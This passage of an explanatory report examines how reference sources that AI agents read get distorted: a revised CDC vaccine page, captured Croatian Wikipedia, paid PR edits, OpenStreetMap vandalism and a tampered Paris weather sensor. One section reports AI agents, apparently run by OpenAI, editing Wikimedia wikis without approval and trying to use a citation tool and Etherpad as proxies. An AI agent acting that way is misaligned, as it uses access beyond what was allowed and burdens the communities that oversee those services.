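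The critics have the much stronger argument. The reviews that HHS cites found few studies of particular vaccines, which is not a sign of harm. For the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, the page itself includes the reviewers' finding of no association, with a high strength of evidence, but then criticises the studies. No safety claim could meet a standard that requires studies to rule out every possibility of harm.

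The CDC's page is misleading even though the agency disclosed most of what advocates of transparency ask for. Unlike the VA with its table, the CDC stated that it had changed the text, which statement it had withdrawn and which law it had relied on. This suggests that the fault does not lie only in unlogged revision. An agent can learn from a log that the owner has changed its position, but it needs the studies, or someone who has read them, to judge whether the new position is right.

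In a later version of the CDC page, the footnote has also changed. It states that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism and no longer mentions the Senate agreement. A reader who sees only this version cannot learn from it why the heading and the text disagree.

### Whether chatbots changed their answers

No published test appears to have compared the same chatbots' answers to the same questions before and after the CDC's revision, so it is unknown whether the new page changed those answers.

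A chatbot that searches the web might have found the revised page within days. One that answers only from its training data would have been unaffected until its developer trained a new model on data that included the page, and even then the page would have been one of thousands of documents on the subject.

In February 2025, before the change, researchers tested five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, with questions worded to draw out misinformation about vaccines and four other health topics. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes the study, and HealthDay reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines.

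The Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics at the University of Pennsylvania ran an informal test almost a year after the revision. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended the measles vaccine and said that the best available evidence shows it does not cause autism. ChatGPT mostly resisted when the testers pressed it for help in refusing the vaccine. It still cited the CDC, but for the recommended doses.

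This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had read the revised page and rejected its claims. The questions were about measles, and MMR is the one vaccine for which the CDC's page still reports strong evidence of no association with autism. A question about the vaccines babies receive in their first six months would have been a harder test, because the page's claims about those vaccines differ most from what medical organisations say.

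A US government chatbot is much less able to contradict government agencies. The White House launched America.gov in September 2026 with a promise of "simple answers only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Gounder asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some things right and some wrong. America.gov launched after the CDC changed its page, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

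If America.gov keeps its promise, it treats official statements as ground truth by design. A chatbot allowed to consult only government sources can't choose to rely on other sources instead, as people seem to do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans were more likely to accept guidance on vaccine safety from the AMA than from the CDC.

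## Wikipedia articles changed by administrators and paid editors

A government agency controls its own web pages, but almost anyone can change an article on Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia written by volunteers, or undo someone else's change. Wikipedia relies on these volunteers to check each other's work. This usually works well enough that YouTube links viewers of flat-earth videos to Wikipedia's article on the subject. The Wikimedia Foundation, the US nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, calls it one of the highest-quality datasets for training language models. But for about a decade, the people with the most power to check Croatian Wikipedia used it to protect their own distortions.

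### How Wikipedia controls edits

On most articles, a reader can edit the text, and the new version goes live as soon as it is saved. The software keeps every earlier version in a revision history, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Anyone can compare two versions and restore the older one, which Wikipedians call a revert. Volunteer patrollers watch a list of recent changes and revert vandalism, often within minutes. Each article also has a talk page where editors argue about wording and sources.

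When editors can't settle a dispute by discussion, administrators, who are volunteers elected by other editors, can step in. They can block an account, delete a page or protect it so that only some people can edit it. On English Wikipedia, the mildest common form of protection shuts out accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits, and the strictest lets only administrators edit.

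Administrators get their powers from bureaucrats, a smaller group of volunteers who carry out appointments. Another group, the checkusers, can see technical data such as the internet addresses behind accounts. They use it to catch sockpuppets, fake accounts that one person runs to look like several people.

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each writes and enforces most of its own rules. Elected volunteers called stewards have powers in every edition. The Wikimedia Foundation's staff also have authority over all editions but rarely intervene in local disputes.

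Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves, their employers or their clients, and asks them to suggest changes on the talk page instead. Anyone who edits for money must disclose who is paying them and on whose behalf they are editing. This rule is hard to enforce because patrollers can see an account's edits but not who pays the person using it.

All these controls need people, and some editions have very few. The Serbian edition has ten active administrators for 704,000 articles, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper The Signpost. Even the English edition was down to 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low.

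### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) reconstructs what happened on Croatian Wikipedia from 15 interviews, mostly with editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across many editions. The Croatian edition opened in February 2003. Between 2005 and 2007 its founders became much less active, and a second generation of administrators took over. According to a founder of the Serbian edition, the leader of this group was for a time "practically the only active bureaucrat", so one person largely controlled who became an administrator.

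Another prominent administrator set up private Discord and Telegram channels, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them on the site. A steward told Kharazian and colleagues that this administrator installed friendly colleagues and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated technical data to clear the administrator in an abuse investigation. The group also used sockpuppets to rig elections for new administrators.

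A group of administrators on Croatian Wikipedia dealt with critics mainly by blocking them. The site had no written policy on when an administrator could block someone, and its page about administrators did not explain how to remove one. When one editor pointed out the site's far-right bias, an administrator blocked them for it, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor, who wrote on LGBT subjects, found that administrators tracked their edits through the list of recent changes and kept deleting them over small points of language or style. The interviewees complained of blocks and deletions rather than page protection, perhaps because the administrators had little need to lock pages when they could block their opponents.

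The article on Jasenovac is the clearest example of what this control made possible. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian edition also gave low death tolls from known deniers the same weight as the work of academic historians.

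The Foundation had an outside expert assess the whole edition and published the results in June 2021. The expert, an anonymous native speaker, concluded that an ideologically aligned group had captured the project. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the assessment, which described the group as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies" who had de facto control from 2011 to 2020. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, adds that the group played down Croatians' convictions for war crimes in the 1990s and relied on biased sources. When other editors objected, members of the group changed the subject, attacked the critics' credibility or bullied them.

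### When the reviewers are the problem

Suppose that in 2018 a historian had changed "collection and labor camp" to "extermination camp" and cited a standard work. An administrator could have reverted the edit at once. On the talk page, the historian would have faced the same administrators, who had already agreed on their answer in a private chat. If the historian had restored the edit, an administrator could have called this disruption and blocked the historian. Another member of the group would probably have heard the appeal. The historian couldn't have asked for a vote to remove the administrator, because the local rules had no procedure for one, and a complaint about sockpuppets would have gone to a checkuser the group had picked.

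Each of these steps is a safeguard when different people carry it out. Here the same few people controlled all of them, so the layers of review shared a single point of failure.

This historian is invented, but real historians had a similar experience on the neighbouring Bosnian edition of Wikipedia. Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* describes a group of Bosnian historians and political scientists who began adding material from academic sources in March 2021. Administrators deleted much of it, sometimes within seconds.

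A captured article can also look more reliable than an honestly edited one, because once the critics have left or been blocked, nobody reverts anything and the text stays stable for years. An agent that treated a lack of disputes as a sign of reliability would have trusted the Croatian page on Jasenovac for the wrong reason. No one has documented an AI system repeating that page, but an agent answering from it alone would probably have passed on the euphemism. Reading the German or English article as well would have revealed the disagreement.

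Kharazian and colleagues asked why the Serbian edition, with a similar readership and equally nationalist subject matter, seemed to escape. They think its early openness was important. One of its founders gave administrator rights to anyone who edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two, which helped the edition attract and keep active newcomers. The community was also politically mixed, and one editor described it as about half liberal and half right-wing. The edition wrote rules for removing administrators and required voters to have had an active account for at least three months, which made it harder to win votes with new sockpuppets. A local Wikimedia association added outside scrutiny.

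This explanation is plausible, though it rests on accounts from a small number of people who mostly opposed the Croatian group. Kharazian and colleagues don't speak the language fluently, and two former administrators who reportedly played key roles did not answer their interview request.

### How the group lost control

Editors had been complaining about Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007, and newspapers since 2010. In 2013 volunteers opened a formal discussion on Meta-Wiki, the site for matters that affect several editions. This was the obvious way around the local administrators, but the group stayed in power for another seven years. The assessment called the failure a sign of "significant weakness" in how the wider Wikimedia community governs itself. Outsiders were probably slow to overrule people who appeared to be the edition's elected leaders, because most volunteers on Meta-Wiki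 can't read Croatian and each edition runs its own affairs.

Another discussion there finally succeeded. It ended in November 2020 with a ban from all Wikimedia projects for the group's leader, an administrator known as Kubura, whom one participant accused of running an "army of socks" (sockpuppet accounts). Many of the other administrators also lost their positions. The Record credits the Foundation with the ban, but Smallbones reports that the volunteers' discussion imposed it. The expert the Foundation had engaged did not start work until February 2021.

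Editors who had left began to return and rewrite articles. By July 2022 the Croatian edition had basic rules on how administrators should behave, but its blocking policy was still a proposal that October. One of the new administrators told Kharazian and colleagues that fighting vandalism took much of the time needed for writing rules. The assessment warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names, and recommended that the Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian communities choose their administrators together. It also suggested that they consider merging, since their speakers understand each other and a larger community is harder to capture. Jan Eissfeldt, who led the Foundation's trust and safety team, conceded that the Foundation had not properly understood the risks of splitting the language into separate editions.

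### Bans imposed by the Foundation

The Foundation can also act without volunteers' agreement. In September 2021, after an internal investigation, its trust and safety team cited "infiltration concerns" on Chinese-language Wikipedia and banned several administrators from all its projects. Later news reports, summarised by Kharazian and colleagues, alleged that the administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, meddled in elections and harassed other volunteers, in one case to the point of physical assault. China has blocked all of Wikipedia since 2019, so editors there face a kind of government pressure that the Croatian group never did.

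On 6 December 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa, including seven administrators of Arabic Wikipedia. It said they had conflicts of interest and had edited to promote outside interests. The human rights organisation Democracy for the Arab World Now accused the Saudi government of controlling the banned users. It connected the case with two Saudi Wikipedians, Osama Khalid and Ziyad al-Sofiani, who were arrested in September 2020 and sentenced to 32 and 8 years in prison. The Foundation's explanation is narrower, and a conflict of interest doesn't by itself establish that a state controlled the users.

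The main objection to such bans is their secrecy. It came up again after the Foundation banned six highly active editors of Serbian Wikipedia on 30 March 2026 and, as usual, published no explanation. An experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six seemed unconnected and included supporters of the Serbian government, opponents of it and people with no obvious politics. Three more administrators then gave up their rights. Some editors published an open letter in protest, and Piotr Konieczny, a longtime Wikipedian, asked what there was to discuss "when the court gives us no rationale". Others welcomed the bans, and one told the magazine Vreme that the edition had been spreading radicalism.

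The Foundation has reasons to keep its evidence private. Publishing it could expose the people who complained, and the Foundation's policy describes these bans as a last resort that several staff members must approve. One commenter also pointed out that the public report on the Croatian edition came out more than half a year after the ban on its leader. But without the evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the Foundation acted fairly. Agent developers also have little information to use, because a list of banned accounts does not show which articles are wrong.

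The Serbian bans also raise doubts about Kharazian and colleagues' theory, because Serbian Wikipedia was the edition that had supposedly resisted capture. Its rules and politically mixed community may have protected it less than the interviewees thought, or only for a while. But the six editors may have broken rules that have nothing to do with bias.

### Paid edits for a public relations firm's clients

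An editor with no special powers can also reshape an article if other editors don't realise who is paying them. In 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, accused the public relations firm Portland Communications of arranging such edits. Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* summarises the Bureau's findings and calls the practice "Wiki-laundering".

According to the Bureau, Portland used paid subcontractors to make the changes. They buried references to critical reporting about Qatar before the 2022 World Cup and obscured mentions of a large terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. They also removed evidence that a billion-dollar project funded by Gates had failed, and promoted one side in the dispute over who governed Libya after Gaddafi.

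Subcontracting makes paid editing hard to spot. If a client pays an agency and the agency pays somebody else to edit, the revision history shows only the last person's account name. Unless that person discloses the arrangement, as the rules require, the edits look to a patroller like an ordinary volunteer's. The Croatian administrators could distort articles openly because they controlled the response to complaints, but a paid editor has to avoid attracting complaints.

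This favours changes that contain no false statements. An editor could add three well-sourced paragraphs about a country's new stadiums above a paragraph about the deaths of the workers who built them. Every sentence would be true, and a patroller would have little reason to revert the edit. An agent that read only the opening of the article would miss the deaths, as would many people. Comparing the article with other sources works best against false statements, which the other sources would contradict. It helps less with omissions, because an agent has to know that something is missing before it can look for it.

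Once editors learn about a paid network, though, they can deal with it through ordinary review. They can go through the accounts' contributions, restore missing content and block the accounts, and nobody in the network has the power to stop them.

### Edits by agents that OpenAI apparently ran

In these cases, people changed a source that AI systems read. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that AI agents had also been editing its wikis, and it believes OpenAI ran them. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the Foundation began looking for such activity after news of "rogue" agents breaking into other online services, and that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

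Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandboxes", which are practice pages for editors. None appeared on pages that general readers would normally see. Greig says the edits "were not published", which is slightly misleading because sandbox edits are saved and anyone who looks for them can read them.

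A few more worrying edits changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation thinks the agents were trying to use the tool as a proxy, so that it would fetch data from other websites for them. An agent could use a proxy to reach a site it can't contact directly, or to hide where a request came from. Agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a public note-taking service the Foundation hosts, as a proxy. Some left notes there about their tasks, but the Foundation found no sign that they used its systems to coordinate with each other.

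The agents also made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service of Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

There is no evidence that these edits misled a reader or another AI system, but they show that agents can write to a reference source without the permission its community requires. Wikipedia accepts automated editing if the operator discloses it and the community approves, and nobody asked for approval here. English Wikipedia had also banned the use of language models to write article text in March 2026, except to suggest basic copyedits and translate from other editions. Neither rule technically prevents an agent from saving an edit.

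The Foundation is more worried that agents could make many misleading edits, which volunteers would then have to find and undo. Another agent might read one of these edits before a volunteer finds it. This hasn't happened in any of the cases the Foundation described, but a mistaken agent with permission to edit could mislead readers without anyone intending harm.

### Whether an open history makes capture easier to find

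A defender of Wikipedia could fairly reply that outsiders know about these cases largely because the site's records are public. Critics of Croatian Wikipedia could link to the edits they objected to and compare its Jasenovac article with those in other languages. The Foundation could publish a list of the edits it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Even when a ban is secret, the banned editor's contributions normally remain public. By contrast, ISW has never published a log showing who put the false Russian advance on its map, and the US health agencies left no note on most of the altered datasets that researchers examined. If a small group of staff had slanted a closed commercial database for ten years, outsiders might never have found out.

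This is a strong argument about detection, but it applies less to correction. Anyone could inspect the Croatian edits in 2013, but the group kept control until 2020. Readers in those seven years got the distorted articles, and most of them probably didn't know that a long discussion in English on another website explained what was wrong.

The public record also lacks some evidence that could expose an insider, such as private Discord chats and a subcontractor's invoices. Only a few people can see checkuser data, which is why a checkuser could fabricate it, and ordinary readers can't see the text of pages that administrators have deleted. The Foundation complained that, even with access to its own servers, it had difficulty investigating the agents' edits and working out who was behind them.

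Bad edits are also caught only if someone checks for them. Editors watch famous English articles closely, but an obscure one may go unexamined for months. An invented title in a card game lasted on Wikipedia long enough for chatbots to repeat it. An agent could in principle read an article's history before relying on it, but if it fetches only the current text, Wikipedia's openness gives it no advantage over a closed database.

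## False edits to OpenStreetMap and the apps that copied them

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers have built since 2004. Corrections to it can take much longer to reach people than corrections to Wikipedia take to reach readers of its site, because many people see OpenStreetMap's data only in other companies' apps, which rely on copies. In August 2018 volunteers removed an antisemitic slur from the map within two hours, but it appeared on people's phones 20 days later.

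### How OpenStreetMap stores and shares its data

OpenStreetMap is a database that software uses to draw maps and calculate routes. Its basic element is a node, a point with a latitude and a longitude. A way is an ordered list of nodes, which can form a line such as a street or an outline such as a building's. Tags describe what an element represents. A short street might be a way with three nodes and the tags "highway=residential", "name=Mill Lane" and "oneway=yes". The last tag means that traffic runs in one direction, and the order of the nodes determines which direction. A person can therefore reverse the direction of traffic on the map by reversing the list, without moving or renaming anything.

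Anyone with a free account can edit OpenStreetMap, and changes go live immediately. The database groups each person's edits into changesets. Seto's *Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha* gives the limits for one changeset as 10,000 elements and 24 hours. To undo a changeset, a volunteer makes a new one that restores the earlier values. The original edit stays in the history, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Change rollback*.

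OpenStreetMap publishes its changes as a stream of small files, some of them every minute. A company can download the whole database once and use the stream to keep its copy current. In *Cyber attacks in the OSM space*, a thread on the project's forum, mappers debated how often companies should update their copies. Frequent updates bring in new vandalism, but infrequent ones miss new road closures, which is the same trade-off as with delaying new edits.

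### The slur on the map of New York

Mapbox, which supplies maps to other businesses, used OpenStreetMap as one of more than 130 data sources. Its customers included Snapchat, Foursquare and the bicycle rental service Citi Bike.

According to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018), a user renamed New York City "Jewtropolis" in OpenStreetMap on 10 August 2018 and gave several landmarks names taken from neo-Nazi memes. OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018) states that the community fixed the damage within two hours and blocked the user. It dates the edit to "a month ago", which seems to be a loose approximation. TechSpot quotes Nelson de Oliveira, one of the Data Working Group volunteers who handle vandalism, as saying that the edit was 20 days old, which matches 10 August.

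By then the edit had entered Mapbox's review system. The Map Room reports that the company's software flagged it on 16 August but that a human reviewer approved it by mistake. It went public at 8:30 UTC on 30 August, or 4:30 a.m. in New York, according to *Zero tolerance for hate speech* by Gundersen, who ran Mapbox. The slur stayed up for four hours. Mapbox removed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it, so if both figures are right, it had been public for about three hours before that report. Some phones showed it for longer because they had stored the map. Time reported that OpenStreetMap's own site did not show it that morning.

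Mapbox's review had mostly worked. Villarreal (2018) reports in *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* that the same person attempted more than 80 changes, that Mapbox's software quarantined all of them, and that reviewers blocked all but the change to the New York label. The software marked that change as significant because it affected a major feature. It did not count the word "Jew" as an additional risk, since the word appears in many legitimate names, so the reviewer had to recognise the slur without help.

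Gundersen admitted that the design had "allowed for a human to be a single point of failure" and promised redundant reviews. Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 changes a day, so a mistake was probably inevitable. Even 99.9% accuracy would leave 70 wrong decisions daily. Two weeks before the edit, *Validation talk at SOTM Milan* (manoharuss, 2018) had advertised a presentation of Mapbox's "bulletproof protection" against vandalism.

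A second reviewer would help, but Mapbox could have stopped the slur more simply by checking, before it published the new label, whether OpenStreetMap still contained it. By 16 August the correct name had been back on OpenStreetMap for six days. This check doesn't require anyone to recognise a slur, so it would also catch harmless-looking errors that volunteers had already fixed.

The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/DWG 2018 09 13* (2018) record that a major user of the data had asked for details of reverts, and that members of the Data Working Group considered keeping a public list of large ones. Companies could then search their copies of the data for the listed edits, but members worried that vandals would compete to get onto the list.

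### One-way streets reversed from a Google address

The slur stood in large letters over New York, but the edits OpenStreetMap had dealt with in January 2012 were much harder to see. In *Google IP Vandalizing OpenStreetMap*, Maron, Slater and Coast (2012) accused two accounts of vandalising the map from an internet address that belonged to Google in India. The edits reversed and deleted one-way streets in London and New York and added an Olympic stadium that did not exist. They also counted at least 17 accounts and more than 102,000 hits from the address over the previous year, but hits are requests to the website, and most of them may not have been edits.

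The post came days after a Kenyan company, Mocality, had caught Google staff misusing its business listings. Maron and colleagues linked the two cases, which made the edits look like part of a corporate campaign, but there is little evidence of one. The Register's *Google accused of vandalising OpenStreetMap* (2012) quotes Tom Hughes, the system administrator who found the edits, calling the post "grossly irresponsible". Hughes saw no difference between these edits and the bogus ones the project received all the time. Google said that two contractors had acted on their own behalf and no longer worked on its projects, according to Mawson's *Google fingered in another hack attack* (2012).

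In an update, Maron and colleagues said they did not know of any coordination, but noted that the edits had continued for many hours over several days, which a new user would not do by accident. One of the accounts resumed after a one-day block. This makes deliberate vandalism likely, but it doesn't implicate Google as a company. The contractors were outsiders to OpenStreetMap who used ordinary accounts with the same write access as everyone else.

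### What a route planner would do with each edit

The slur caused far more outrage than the reversed streets, but it would have had little effect on an agent planning a delivery. It changed only a label, so a route through Manhattan would have been the same. A search for "New York" might have failed, but a language model that saw the new name would probably have recognised it as vandalism.

Suppose somebody reverses Mill Lane, a one-way street where traffic runs north, in OpenStreetMap. The delivery agent asks a routing service for a route and receives directions and an arrival time, but not the list of nodes. The service now sends southbound vans down Mill Lane against the traffic, and the instruction to turn into Mill Lane looks like any other. The drivers will normally see the no-entry sign, and one of them may report the error.

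The error is harder to notice with the northbound vans. The service now treats Mill Lane as forbidden to them and sends them round the block, so their drivers never see that the map is wrong. Each van loses perhaps two minutes, and the error could last for months.

This is inference, and the accounts of the 2012 edits do not mention anyone who took a wrong turn because of them. But a reversed street is as plausible as the false answers that most agents accepted in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. A contributor to the forum thread on cyber attacks similarly wrote that damage to how an app functions is "less obvious but just as easy" as damage to what it displays. Obscene labels are also comparatively rare, at 50 per million changes according to Mapbox's *Validating every change* (2018), against 570 incorrect labels and 100 harmful deletions.

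Poor road signs and an error by a well-known mobile phone brand sent vehicles down private roads in North Yorkshire, England, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q4 2023*. The complaint went to OpenStreetMap, although its data was correct, and the brand then corrected its own map. An agent's developer could easily blame the wrong source in the same way, because many services mix OpenStreetMap with other data.

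### Mass deletions in Israel and the limit on new accounts

A vandal with a script can do much more damage than one who edits by hand. In *What happens when VGI is threatened*, a paper on volunteered geographic information (VGI), Grinberger and Minghini (2024) reconstruct the worst recent case from chat logs and forum threads. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later published the full analysis.

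On 20 October 2023, thirteen days after Hamas attacked Israel, two Israeli mappers reported offensive comments on their edits. By the next day, the local community had found three new accounts deleting and distorting data on a large scale. The Data Working Group banned them, but new accounts replaced them, and together they made tens of thousands of edits. Most of the data for Tel Aviv disappeared. Their scripts also distorted random objects that crossed Israel, including coastlines that continue far beyond it, so the damage spread as far as Crete and Turkey. One user retaliated by "annexing" part of the Gaza Strip on the map.

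The false edits were hard to undo. In *Vandalism and blocks in Israel*, a thread from the time, a volunteer listed 66,000 nodes that an automatic revert had failed to restore. The volunteer suspected that most had failed because other people had already tried to repair them, not always well. A script can easily restore a node if the vandal's version is the latest, but if someone has since moved the node partway back, the script must find the last good version among several. The volunteer eventually asked people to report errors and stop using web-based revert tools, which were making things worse.

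Better scripts made the later repairs much faster, according to the Data Working Group's report, but very few people did the work. The group had 11 active members that quarter, and the five busiest handled 91% of its cases. In *Add the ability to rate limit edits*, zstadler (2023), an Israeli mapper outside the group, reported spending more than three weeks on reverts.

A company that updated its copy in those weeks could have received a map with missing streets, partly repaired streets or both. An agent searching that copy for a hospital in Tel Aviv might have found none. That would be a serious failure, but an empty result for a large city would at least give the agent or its user a reason to doubt the data.

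OpenStreetMap responded by limiting how many edits an account can make per hour, based partly on the account's seniority. HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* gives the limit on a user's first day as 1,000 edits an hour. A simple rectangular building takes five edits (four nodes and a way), so a newcomer can add about 200 buildings an hour. These limits make deleting a city slow unless the vandal has many accounts.

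Grinberger and Minghini found that developers had discussed a limit for some time but adopted it only after a member of the Data Working Group pointed Israeli mappers to the debate and they joined it. They see this as a sign of resilience, because people from different parts of the project could organise quickly in an emergency. They also see a risk, because a handful of people reacting to a local event changed the rules for the whole world without a general consensus. The 2025 version of *What happens when VGI is threatened* describes the underlying conflict as between reducing vulnerability and keeping the project open.

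The rate limit also hindered some honest newcomers. Missing Maps, a humanitarian project, holds events where volunteers trace buildings in poorly mapped places. Another forum thread, *The new rate limiting prevents participants to Missing Maps mapathons from saving*, began with a complaint that the limit was stopping these volunteers from saving their work. In August 2025, Woazboat (2025) described in *Add the ability to rate limit edits* a new account whose edited buildings came out scrambled, presumably because the server had accepted some of the moved nodes and blocked others, in which case the limit had itself added false data to the map. Supporters of the limit, including zstadler, thought it would be worse to lose experienced mappers who were tired of repairing vandalism.

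They may well be right, but a rate limit can't stop a vandal from reversing a street's direction, which takes a single edit. It is also less effective if the vandal can keep opening accounts. weeklyOSM (2026) reported that in January 2026 OpenStreetMap temporarily blocked new registrations over Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, after sustained abuse by a "malicious actor", but it gave no details of the abuse.

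### Automatic flags and delayed copies

To find smaller edits, volunteers use OSMCha, a tool that applies rules to each changeset and flags suspicious ones, such as changesets by anyone with fewer than five edits or those that delete more than 1,000 elements. Seto collected all 740,038 changesets that OSMCha had recorded in Japan from 2022 to 2025. The share that OSMCha flagged fell from 40.7% to 28.8%, which Seto attributes mainly to changes in the rules rather than better mapping.

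OSMCha's flags for altered motorways and trunk roads fell from 10,836 in 2023 to zero in 2025, and its flags for invalid tag changes fell from 11,148 to zero. Over the same period, flags for users with several past blocks rose from 177 to 3,710. Seto concludes that OSMCha had moved from checking whether the data is plausible toward checking how the user behaves. Some data checks remained, such as one for streets that cross without a junction, but an established mapper who reversed one street would probably attract less attention than a beginner who drew a park correctly.

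OSMCha flagged about 68,000 Japanese changesets as suspicious in 2025, far more than volunteers could examine closely, and most flagged edits are not vandalism. Companies that copy the map can help check edits because they have staff and data that the volunteers lack. Mapbox was already publishing its detections through OSMCha in 2018, and the OpenStreetMap Foundation (2026) reports a meeting with TomTom, a navigation company, about sharing signs of possible vandalism.

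Another proposal, from the forum thread on cyber attacks, is a second database containing only elements that have been stable for a day, a week or a month. Like Polymarket's newer rule that red shading must persist, this would filter out short-lived errors such as the slur, which lasted two hours. But a reversed street that nobody noticed for a month would pass as stable.

A company that follows OpenStreetMap's updates will normally receive a correction eventually. A scraped copy doesn't receive these updates, so any error in it remains until its owner collects the data again. According to weeklyOSM, AI bots tried to scrape the map through more than 100,000 internet addresses in the week of the Tor block.

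## The Paris airport thermometer used to settle weather bets

In April 2026, a thermometer at a Paris airport twice gave readings that were far too high. Polymarket was using its readings to settle bets, and a few accounts won tens of thousands of dollars. Someone most likely warmed the sensor. Nobody appears to have edited anything, whereas the people who falsified OpenStreetMap and the ISW map did it by editing them.

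### Two spikes at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket runs a daily bet on the highest temperature in Paris. In early April it used a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle this bet. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. Traders could bet for or against a particular temperature, such as 18°C.

The temperature at the station averaged 18°C on the afternoon of 6 April. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that the reading rose suddenly to 22°C at about 7 p.m. and then fell back. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* (Mealha) reports a rise of 4°C in twelve minutes.

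The second spike, on 15 April, was a little sharper. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to cool when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. Each spike was the station's highest reading of the day.

DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that a new account won nearly $14,000 on 6 April by staking $735 on a high of 21°C. The account won another $2,200 by betting that the high would not be 18°C. On 15 April, a different account staked $119 against a high of 18°C and made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). A third account turned $500 into more than $3,000 that day by betting on 22°C.

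The $119 bet cost about half a cent a share, so other traders must have considered a high of 18°C practically certain, even though the station had already reached 18.8°C. That brief peak may not have entered the record that settled the bet, because airports publish their readings in whole degrees and at set times, as in a Charles de Gaulle report reproduced by the US weather agency NOAA (2025). Rounding may also explain why some accounts give 21°C as the winning temperature on 6 April and others 22°C.

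Estimates of the total winnings differ too. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* attributes around $34,000 to one unknown user, while Analytics Insight's *Polymarket Faces Integrity Questions as Paris Weather Bets Deliver $37,000* gives the higher figure in its title. The two articles probably counted different bets. The four wins described above total roughly $40,000 and went to three accounts, and no public evidence shows whether one person controlled them all. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the typical daily amount for Paris that month.

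### What Météo-France found and what remains rumour

Météo-France's technicians analysed the sensor data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system, and confirmed the filing on 21 April, according to BeInCrypto's *A Paris Airport Thermometer Just Exposed Crypto’s Oldest Unsolved Problem*. It based the complaint partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", but did not say what they were, and a spokesman declined to answer further questions.

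The anomalies, the inspection and the complaint are well established, but the story that somebody used a hairdryer is not. It began as speculation among weather enthusiasts and Polymarket traders, some of whom were joking. Others suggested a cigarette lighter. Two meteorologists think a heat source is plausible. Ruben Hallali, who runs a firm that certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that holding one near the sensor's housing for a few minutes could add several degrees without leaving an obvious trace. Paul Marquis, quoted in Analytics Insight, thought a heating device near the probe was the best explanation. The station is reportedly accessible from a public roadside.

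Hallali's explanation fits the readings well but is slightly hard to reconcile with the physical findings. If a hairdryer leaves no obvious trace, whoever did this may also have done something else, such as opening or moving part of the instrument.

It is also unclear who did it. The account that made $21,398 had staked about twenty times its usual amount, and its owner deleted it after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. This is suspicious, but a trader watching the station's live data could have bought cheap shares just after the jump without having caused it. The winners are also hard to identify because the versions of Polymarket available to French users did not verify their identities, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from ANJ, France's gambling regulator.

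The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the police office for combating cybercrime. There had been no further official news when ANJ published its notice in July, and nobody has announced an arrest or a charge since. ANJ wrote that weather sensors "may have been hacked", which could suggest a computer break-in, but Météo-France has mentioned only the physical findings and the sensor data as evidence.

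On 16 July the regulator ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website for promoting illegal gambling. Dawson (2026) reported in August, in *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator’s blocking action*, that Polymarket had challenged the order.

### Why a secure database would have stored the false reading

Even a perfectly protected Météo-France database would have accepted a reading from a heated sensor. Its protections might have allowed only the station to add readings, required two people to approve any correction, and had the station sign each reading with a secret key so that nobody could alter it on the way. If somebody then held a heater beside the sensor and warmed the air in the housing to 21.9°C, the thermometer would measure 21.9°C. The station would sign and send that value, and the database would verify the signature, store the reading and log the time.

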